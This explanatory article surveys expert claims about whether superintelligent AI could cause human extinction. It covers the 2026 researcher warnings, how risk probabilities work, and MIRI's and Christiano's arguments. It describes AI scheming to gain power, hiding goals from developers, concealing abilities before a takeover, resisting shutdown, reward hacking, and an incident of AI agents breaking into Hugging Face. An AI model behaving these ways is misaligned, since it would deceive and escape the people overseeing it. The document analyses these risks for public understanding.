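# Will Humanity Survive the Coming Decades? Claims of Doom and Safety and How They Are Assessed

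## The question and the terms it uses

Human extinction is the death of every member of *Homo sapiens*. Researchers study how it might result from natural events, such as an asteroid impact, and from human activity, such as nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change, and artificial intelligence. They disagree widely about how likely it is in the coming decades. Much of the recent argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

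### The warnings of September 2026

For years that argument stayed mostly among specialists. It reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and explained why in a long thread on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but raced anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly.

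Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), replied the same day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He narrowed the claim in a follow-up post, printed in Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. There he called the risk from present models low and said his worry was recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. As GDN Online noted, he did not explain how AI would kill all humans.

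Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Similar earlier warnings drew far less attention. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Lichtenberg suggested that the difference was partly due to the American public having since turned against data centres. Another cause may have been what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence of whether the warning is true.

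Some of the response was supportive. Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, endorsed Coxon's account. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and independent senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

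The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies' stock market debuts, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). In his own defense, Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. His departure doesn't rule out a financial motive among the colleagues who stayed, but a motive to exaggerate would not show that the estimate is wrong. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputed the substance of the warnings in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doubted that agents built on language models (programs that repeatedly ask a model what to do next and then do it) could become superintelligent on their own, and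 thought it outrageous that people who believed they could should keep building them.

### The four parts of a claim

A complete claim about humanity's survival specifies an outcome, a period, a condition and a probability. Changing any of these changes the claim, even if the headline stays the same.

Hubinger's sentence is more precise than most. The outcome is that AI kills all humans, which excludes extinction by other causes and disasters that some people survive. The period runs to about September 2036. Coxon's period, "by the end of the decade", ends in December 2030 at the latest, less than halfway through Hubinger's. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men accurately but summed up their warnings as concerning "this decade".

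Hubinger attached no condition to the figure, so it covers every way the decade might go, including futures in which nobody builds superintelligence and futures in which somebody works out how to align it. Maxwell (2026) added a condition in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describing a 10% chance "without proper safeguards". This is a milder claim, because if the risk is 10% without safeguards and there is some chance of having them, the overall risk is below 10%.

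Maxwell also dropped the "greater than" sign from Hubinger's probability, which was a minimum. Someone who privately thinks the probability is 15% could have written the same sentence as someone who thinks it is 60%. Coxon gave no probability, and "could" is compatible with both one chance in two and one in a million.

| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
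| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Coxon | AI kills "us all" | To the end of the decade | None | "Could" |
| Marks | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "Next few years" | None | "Could" |
| Christiano | Permanent loss of control over superintelligence | None | Someone builds it without more robust alignment | "I expect" |

The term p(doom) needs the same care. It is the AI industry's shorthand for a person's stated probability that AI causes a disaster on the scale of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* pointed out that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Reports can also differ on what one person's number refers to. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given odds of 10% to 20%. Lichtenberg reported these as the odds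 of an AI-driven "catastrophe", while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported them as the odds of human extinction.

### What counts as the outcome

Marks's phrase "or similarly bad outcomes" irritated the researcher Sebastian Benthall, who asked in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) what could be as bad as human extinction. His complaint about the wording is fair, but the literature does offer answers, and four terms cover most of them.

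*Human extinction* is the narrowest term. An asteroid like the ten-kilometre one that struck 66 million years ago would cause it if nobody lived through the aftermath, and scholars dispute whether anybody would. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) observe in *Extinction of the human species* that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. If a few thousand people survived and could do both, humanity would not be extinct.

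An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential that leaves people alive. An example of the second kind is a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors' descendants never recover. A collapse followed by rebuilding a thousand years later would not qualify, however many people it killed, because the loss would not be permanent. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose own wording refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans. People also dispute whether a transformed or replaced humanity would count as having survived.

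*Global catastrophe* has no single agreed definition. Forecasters need a measurable threshold, and they commonly use an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, which today would be more than 800 million people. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5%, so it would not qualify. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could easily exceed the threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate of over two billion deaths, most of them from famine after smoke dimmed the sun, though a rival group of modellers expects less smoke and a milder result. Even at the higher estimate, about three quarters of humanity would survive, and most other global catastrophes would also not cause extinction.

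*Permanent disempowerment* is a state in which humans live on but have lost control of their future for good. For example, AI systems might run the economy, the armies and the governments and keep people fed, but people could not vote them out, switch them off or persuade them. Most writers would class this as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. Christiano's warning comes close to this. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He expects the loss of control but says only that deaths could follow, and he refers to most people rather than everyone.

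### What the probabilities mean

Hubinger's 10% is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes something, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Insurers can base a figure for house fires on counts of houses and fires, but no one can count human extinctions. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) criticises Hubinger's post mainly on this point. He grants that such numbers can help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects that when the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist, they assume that data or a model lies behind it. Hinton is blunter, even about his own estimate. He told CNN that anybody who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

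To hold a subjective probability of 10% for an event is to find it as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. The probability also has to fit with the person's other beliefs. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 10% chance must give its absence 90%, and cannot give extinction from all causes together only 5%. These rules don't determine which number to start from, so two people can follow them perfectly and still hold 1% and 90% for the same event.

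Small differences between such numbers can matter because the stakes are so large. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who describes himself as very uncertain about the danger, writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if researchers could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is the standard calculation, which multiplies the reduction in probability, 0.001, by the number of people alive, about eight billion. The multiplication is sound, but the result depends on whether the 0.1% is accurate.

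Many of the sharpest disagreements turn on conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another happens first. Write E for extinction caused by AI within the decade and S for the arrival of superintelligence within it. Then P(E | S), read "the probability of E given S", is the chance of extinction in those futures where superintelligence arrives. The overall probability combines two kinds of future:

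P(E) = P(S) × P(E | S) + P(not S) × P(E | not S)

Suppose, for simplicity, that AI short of superintelligence cannot kill everyone, so that the second half of the sum is zero. One forecaster thinks superintelligence is 90% likely to arrive within the decade and 12% likely to kill everyone if it does. Another thinks it is 12% likely to arrive and 90% likely to kill everyone if it does. Both put the overall risk at 10.8%, and both could agree with Hubinger's sentence. But if a company announced a working superintelligence tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise only to 12%, while the second's would rise to 90%.

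### From a yearly risk to a longer one

Some estimates come as an extinction rate, the probability of extinction per year, and others cover a decade or a century. To compare them one has to convert. If the risk in a given year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The risk over the whole period is whatever remains:

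risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Risk per year | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |

Adding up the yearly risks gives nearly the right total when the risks are small and the period is short. For larger risks or longer periods, it overstates the danger, because humanity can die out only once. A 1% risk each year for a hundred years would add up to certain extinction, but the true figure is about 63%.

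The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which few people believe about AI. Hubinger's 10% over ten years works out at about 1.05% a year, which would come to 27% over thirty years. But he is worried about the arrival of one particular technology. The danger might be close to nothing until then, very high for a year or two, and low again afterwards if people came through it with AI under control. When the risk varies from year to year, the total risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of survival: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

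Uncertainty about the yearly risk also changes the thirty-year risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%. The thirty-year risk is then about 23%, half of what it would be at a yearly risk of 2%. This is lower than the 26% that the table gives for the average yearly risk of 1%, because each year that humanity survives makes the zero-risk case a little more probable.

### Four positions

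The most pessimistic people think superintelligence would kill everyone, so extinction within decades is close to certain unless the world refrains from building it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, has put the odds of doom at 99.99%. Many others, including Hubinger and Christiano, see a serious risk that people can still avoid. Others think extinction is very unlikely, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Some, including Gold, think nobody has the evidence to put a number on the risk.

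## The case that superintelligent AI would certainly kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for the most pessimistic position in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. They hold that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding of AI, everyone will die.

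Yudkowsky and Soares put the probability of human extinction close to 1 if superintelligence is built with present methods, but they leave open how likely it is to be built. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, places Yudkowsky's prediction "north of 99%". MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay-length version of the same argument, gives a lower figure, "upward of 90%", but its condition is that governments make no aggressive response soon. The two figures are compatible because AI progress might stall even if governments did nothing. If superintelligence were 95% likely to arrive without government action, and 99% likely to kill everyone once it did, the risk of extinction without government action would be about 94%.

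### Engineers grow AI instead of designing it

A modern AI model contains hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which determine what it does. Engineers don't choose these weights. A training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers know a lot about this procedure, called gradient descent, but very little about how the resulting model works inside. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this distinction in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, because they think experts who claim to understand AI often mean only that they understand the procedure.

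Few people in the field dispute this, but they disagree about what follows from it. Some researchers work on interpretability, which tries to find out what the weights compute. If they succeed, they might be able to find a dangerous goal and remove it. MIRI doubts this would work, for two reasons. The persistence and resourcefulness that would make an AI dangerous also make it useful, so there is no separate "badness" circuit to look for. And developers who reject every version with dangerous-looking thoughts may end up selecting versions that hide them better. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the hidden goals would be bad, since nobody can read another person's brain either and most people are not murderers.

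### Whether an AI would want anything

Many newcomers object that a machine has no desires. Timothy Gowers made this objection in an unreleased three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, recorded in January 2025. His main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all. The philosopher Maarten Boudry still holds a view close to this. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry (2026) answers "nothing much". In earlier work, he and Simon Friederich argued that natural selection gave animals their drive to survive and dominate, whereas companies select AI systems for usefulness to people, more like farmers breeding livestock.

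The argument does not require an AI to have desires in the human sense. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world in ways that bring about a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this within a game. It has no feelings, but it finds another plan if an opponent blocks the first, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. The argument holds that an AI able to run a large engineering project would need the same persistence in the wider world, and companies are trying hard to build one. Such an AI would not need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because almost any goal is harder to achieve if the system pursuing it stops running.

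Gowers now calls his old case a "layer-1" argument, one that occurs to people when they first consider the subject and that has had a standard reply for years. He compares people who rely on such arguments to climate deniers who have not spent two seconds looking up the answer. By October 2026 he had read Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he thought was better than he had expected, and had learned the more disturbing details of an incident that July in which AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. He still did not adopt the book's conclusion or argue for any particular level of risk. The same caution seems right for the Stockfish example. It shows that a program can pursue a goal without feelings, but Stockfish's programmers chose its goal, and it has never tried to prevent anyone from shutting it down.

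### Why training might produce the wrong goals

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Evolution is the standard illustration. Natural selection favoured traits that led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but people did not evolve a single-minded wish for descendants. Among the traits they did evolve was a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects that an AI system would similarly acquire goals that matched the intended one during training but diverged from it once the system was clever enough to create options that training had never included.

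Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, a term from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a goal that would be safe to give a superintelligence. MIRI considers the inner problem more basic because developers can't yet reliably instil even a badly chosen goal.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book relies on the comparison with evolution instead of evidence and offers no theory that data could refute. Even MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also inspect the results and change the training, which evolution could not do. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce goals other than the one it selects for, but not how often this happens or how far the goals would differ from the intended ones when people direct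 the process.

A second argument tries to supply the missing frequency by counting possible goals. It holds that only a tiny fraction of the goals a superintelligence might have are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligence will probably have one of the others. MIRI compares this to a lottery in which most tickets lose. The best-known criticism of such reasoning is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). It mainly targets a version by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith observes that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

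Belrose and Pope answer with a parody about a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits each. There are 100 million such problems, and the training set in the experiment they describe contained 992 of them. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and the rest in any way at all has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways are wrong on almost all the other problems. Judging by these numbers alone, one would expect the network to memorise its 992 answers and fail on everything new, but it learns to add. Training can also produce bad networks. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones, and these often lay close to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

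According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely because there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later post, uses a nineteenth-century puzzle, Bertrand's paradox, to show what can go wrong. If you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle with its corners touching the edge, then draw a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle), how likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

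- If you pick its two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
- If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the answer is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle to be the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats its own options as equally likely, and the question has no answer until someone specifies how to choose the chord. Similarly, "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how training determines goals.

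One reader of the post objected that almost any way of laying out the possible goals makes friendly ones a tiny share, unless you write friendliness in from the start. The author replied that most of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would presumably produce something without legs, yet legs turned out to be easy to select for. Nobody knows whether "don't kill us" is as easy to select for. The author still gives counting arguments some weight as a starting point, unlike Belrose and Pope. Defenders of the arguments also point out that networks generalise well today partly because engineers spent years learning how to make them do so, and were free to fail repeatedly along the way.

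Counting can't justify a probability of 99%, because the answer depends so heavily on how one counts. But Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they say there is very little reason left to worry. They expect an AI to keep behaving like its training data, but they acknowledge that nobody knows which of its patterns of behaviour it would follow in unfamiliar situations, and a real opportunity to take over the world would be extremely unfamiliar.

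### Why an indifferent AI would be deadly

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people in pursuit of its goals, without hating anyone. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site. Whatever a system is trying to do, more energy, material and control will usually help. People use resources that the system could put to other purposes, and they might switch it off or build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if they posed no threat, machinery that copied itself exponentially could give off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

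AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions whether every AI with goals would try to control everything. The argument is clearest for a utility maximiser, an agent that always takes whatever action leads to the best outcome by its own measure. Such an agent has a reason to control everything, since anything might help a little. Two maximisers can be rivals even if their goals look compatible. If one wants everything to be red and the other wants everything to be a cube, they could settle for red cubes but would still compete for the energy to make them. An AI could be goal-directed enough to run a company without being a maximiser, just as people pursue careers without trying to seize the solar system. This weakens the inference from having goals to wanting everything, though less so if competition rewards the most single-minded systems.

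Others hope that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. MIRI replies that this gives the weaker party no protection once the stronger one would gain more by taking what it has. People did not keep trading with horses once they had cars, and they turned many of the surplus horses into glue. I think this reply refutes the argument from trade, but an AI might still spare people for some other reason.

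The argument is most open to challenge on whether an AI might care slightly about people. Soares made the case that it would be indifferent in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Christiano replied in a comment that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was "more like a 50% than a 99%". He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so an AI that cared about people even very slightly would find it worth leaving them alive. Humans, the only example we have of intelligent minds, care about weaker creatures far more than that.

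In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that slight kindness is easier to produce than full kindness. He treats the two as one problem, so anyone who could make an AI slightly kind could also make it fully kind. He and Soares add, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it might act that way for many reasons. This is a good reason not to count on kindness, but it gives little reason to be sure there would be none, since goals that emerge from a messy process might include a little of almost anything. Even if slight kindness left some people alive, they might have permanently lost control of their future, so Christiano's reply is more reassuring about extinction than about existential catastrophe.

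### Why people would lose the conflict

MIRI pictures a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI equates this with two hundred years of scientific progress, which is too generous because, as it concedes, experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks. It argues that fast thinkers would find ways to run fewer experiments. Designers of space probes can't run many tests, so they plan carefully and use simulations, and a superintelligence could do the same for every project. It could also work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which would build and test things much faster than human-sized equipment can. In MIRI's account, it would conceal its abilities until it was ready, and it could prepare several attacks, only one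 of which had to succeed.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that killing everyone is much harder than killing most people. But a hostile superintelligence could search for survivors, which a war or a virus doesn't do. If it were as far ahead as MIRI supposes, it is hard to see how people would win. But it might not be that far ahead when the conflict began. If AI improved slowly enough, any one system might face many others of nearly equal ability, some of them working for people.

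### One chance to get it right

Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method would fail for superintelligence because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to fix it. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but the behaviour of a system with no chance of taking over doesn't reveal what it would do if it had one. MIRI compares this to testing whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Adler (2025) calls the problem "one-strike-and-you're-out" in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but stresses that the book does not treat alignment as impossible.

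Christiano had already given the main objection in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that alignment has to work the first time it matters, but argued that researchers can learn from failures before then. If AI improves gradually, he argued, they will see deception and sabotage in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and can test remedies on those systems. He also argued that AI will speed up alignment research well before it can overpower everyone.

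MIRI is not persuaded that gradual progress would let developers solve alignment. It argues that a fix that works on a weak system may only teach stronger ones to hide their intentions, and that a developer who asks an unaligned AI to solve alignment is relying on a system whose trustworthiness is in doubt. The gradual period might also be short if AI systems soon take over the work of improving AI.

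However, MIRI's researchers do treat weaker systems as relevant. Their treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), cites lying and cheating by current models as evidence that developers are not on track. This is fair, since failing an easy test is stronger evidence of danger than passing one is of safety. But if failures in current systems are some evidence about superintelligence, successful repairs to those systems should be too.

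Suppose every attempt to align a superintelligence had a 90% chance of failing. If people could survive their failures and make ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten failed would be about 35%. With only one attempt, it would be 90%. Getting from there to 99%, or from "likely" to "certain", requires the further claim that whatever people learn beforehand will hardly improve the odds. Yudkowsky and Soares support that claim mainly by pointing out that nobody has a theory connecting how an AI behaves in training with how it would behave with real power. They are right, and this is a very good reason not to build superintelligence yet. But it is a much weaker reason to be 99% sure that alignment would fail, because without such a theory nobody can rule out that it would succeed by luck.

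### Yampolskiy's argument from impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy is also almost certain that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think people could align a superintelligence if they had long enough to work out how, whereas Yampolskiy thinks nobody could ever control one. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that people can't predict exactly what a cleverer agent will do, because they would have to be as clever as the agent to do so. A complete explanation of its decisions would be too complicated for them to follow, and a simplified one would leave something out. He adds that they can't fully verify the agent either, because any verifier would itself need verifying.

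In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yampolskiy likened safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such a system would have to keep learning, modifying itself and dealing with malicious users forever without making one fatal mistake. Fridman had asked about the next hundred years, a longer period than Hubinger's ten.

A fixed yearly risk adds up to near-certainty over a long enough period, but the risk might not stay fixed. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total over all future time would be just under 2%. Yampolskiy expects the danger to persist because the systems will keep changing and improving. He may be right, but this is a forecast about engineering that no impossibility proof establishes. The limits he describes show at most that nobody can guarantee safety, just as nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash.

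### The proposed halt

Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once people understand far more about what they are doing. If they thought control was impossible, they would have to oppose ever building it. So they are not fatalists, although Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded like one. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

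Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to put the halt into practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to include every country. The nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone, and someone else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused.

The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP, used to train an AI model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low: DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times as much. To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely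 used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. The treaty would therefore also ban research towards superintelligence, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect such work. Countries that refused to cooperate could face sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up America's technological lead and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments. They thought it technically sufficient when they wrote it in November 2025, but warned that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

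The philosopher William MacAskill, who puts the existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%, thinks that promoting the book's view could do harm. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he worries that readers will decide a decades-long ban will never happen and give up, or will neglect easier ways to reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and they propose stages by which governments could work up to the treaty. They also argue that governments need not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty to want the treaty, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

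## The case that catastrophe is a serious risk but not a certainty

Many researchers accept much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but still think humanity has a fair chance. They tend to put the risk from AI between about 10% and 50%. Hubinger, for example, estimates more than 10% within a decade, and *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI over the coming century. In late 2026 several people gave higher figures, some for much shorter periods.

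### Estimates from late 2026

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks in Toronto, by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and controlling what happens on Earth, while anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or shortly after the takeover. His warning was about humanity losing control, with extinction as one possible result.

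Christiano thinks a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview given a week later, he says the risk over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go at full speed. He also sees "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

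Some of the coverage changed these claims. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more precise than Christiano's phrase, which could also mean 6% or 15%. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applies the coin flip to "the next year or so" instead of three years. Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misalignment will stop people from living normally, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage. That figure is compatible with the 10% for takeover, since AI could badly disrupt people's lives without taking over.

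Nikola Jurkovic works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. On 26 November, he published an open letter to his family. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* that Jurkovic gives humanity about even odds of being "destroyed or disempowered" by the end of 2030, unless there is "a substantial deliberate slowdown" in work on the most advanced AI. Because he combines the two outcomes, we can't tell from his figure how likely he thinks extinction is.

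Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said at a summit on 23 October that there is a one in three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In September he had given roughly the same odds in the Guardian, but for an AI takeover and with no time limit. Both figures are probably rough, because if they were exact, he would have to believe that almost any takeover would happen within ten years and kill everyone. Turner called his estimate an intuitive judgment, not the output of a formal model.

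| Speaker | Outcome | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None | "More like" 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | Humanity "destroyed or disempowered" | To the end of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | About 50% |
| Jurkovic | AI takeover, or badly disrupted everyday life | To the end of 2027 | None | 5–20% |
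| Turner | AI kills humanity | Ten years | None | One in three |

Christiano's figures are reasonably consistent. A risk of 10% a year would come to 27% over three years. His three-year figure is higher because it assumes full speed, and because he thinks much of the danger lies beyond the first year. His one-year figures also roughly indicate how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be. Suppose that an AI would have to be superintelligent to take over within the year. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving at full speed, and takeover has a chance of more than 10%, then superintelligence would have to lead to takeover at least 30% of the time. This minimum is compatible with a much more pessimistic view, but his figures don't imply the 99% that Yudkowsky would give.

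### Why they reject both extremes

Christiano's reasons for worry are close to MIRI's. Companies train AI with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In his September statement, which 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026) translated into Chinese, he said this teaches models to get as much reward as they can. Researchers have long thought such training could lead models to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done, and he thinks recent incidents show that this possibility is more than theoretical. He also fears that recursive self-improvement will make capabilities grow faster than people can find and correct the faults.

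Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described almost the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's view of the timing has changed partly because, as Constantin reports, OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but little evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn on people. Someone could accept all of them and still think alignment was 90% likely to succeed.

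Christiano sees some hope for alignment. He expects better ways of grading models' work and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) to help for the next few generations of AI. He thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control, and hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves as they improve. MIRI distrusts this plan, but an approach with a 40% chance of working is far from certain to fail.

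Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is also both hopeful and worried. In *Geoffrey Irving*, a 2024 TIME profile, he describes alignment as a solvable problem on which progress is slow, so people might build very powerful AI before they learn how to control it. He returned to the question of timing in an October 2026 TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. If he is right, the outcome depends on how fast alignment research and AI capabilities research each progress, and nobody can predict either speed well enough to justify putting the chance of catastrophe at 99% or 1%.

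Dismissing the risk would require confidence that superintelligence is far off, that it would be friendly, or that people could stop it in time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers three arguments that critics commonly make in the media, including that people will have many checkpoints at which to intervene before AI becomes dangerous. Checkpoints only help if somebody notices the danger and acts. Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. Checkpoints are a good reason to put the risk below 99%, but not to ignore it.

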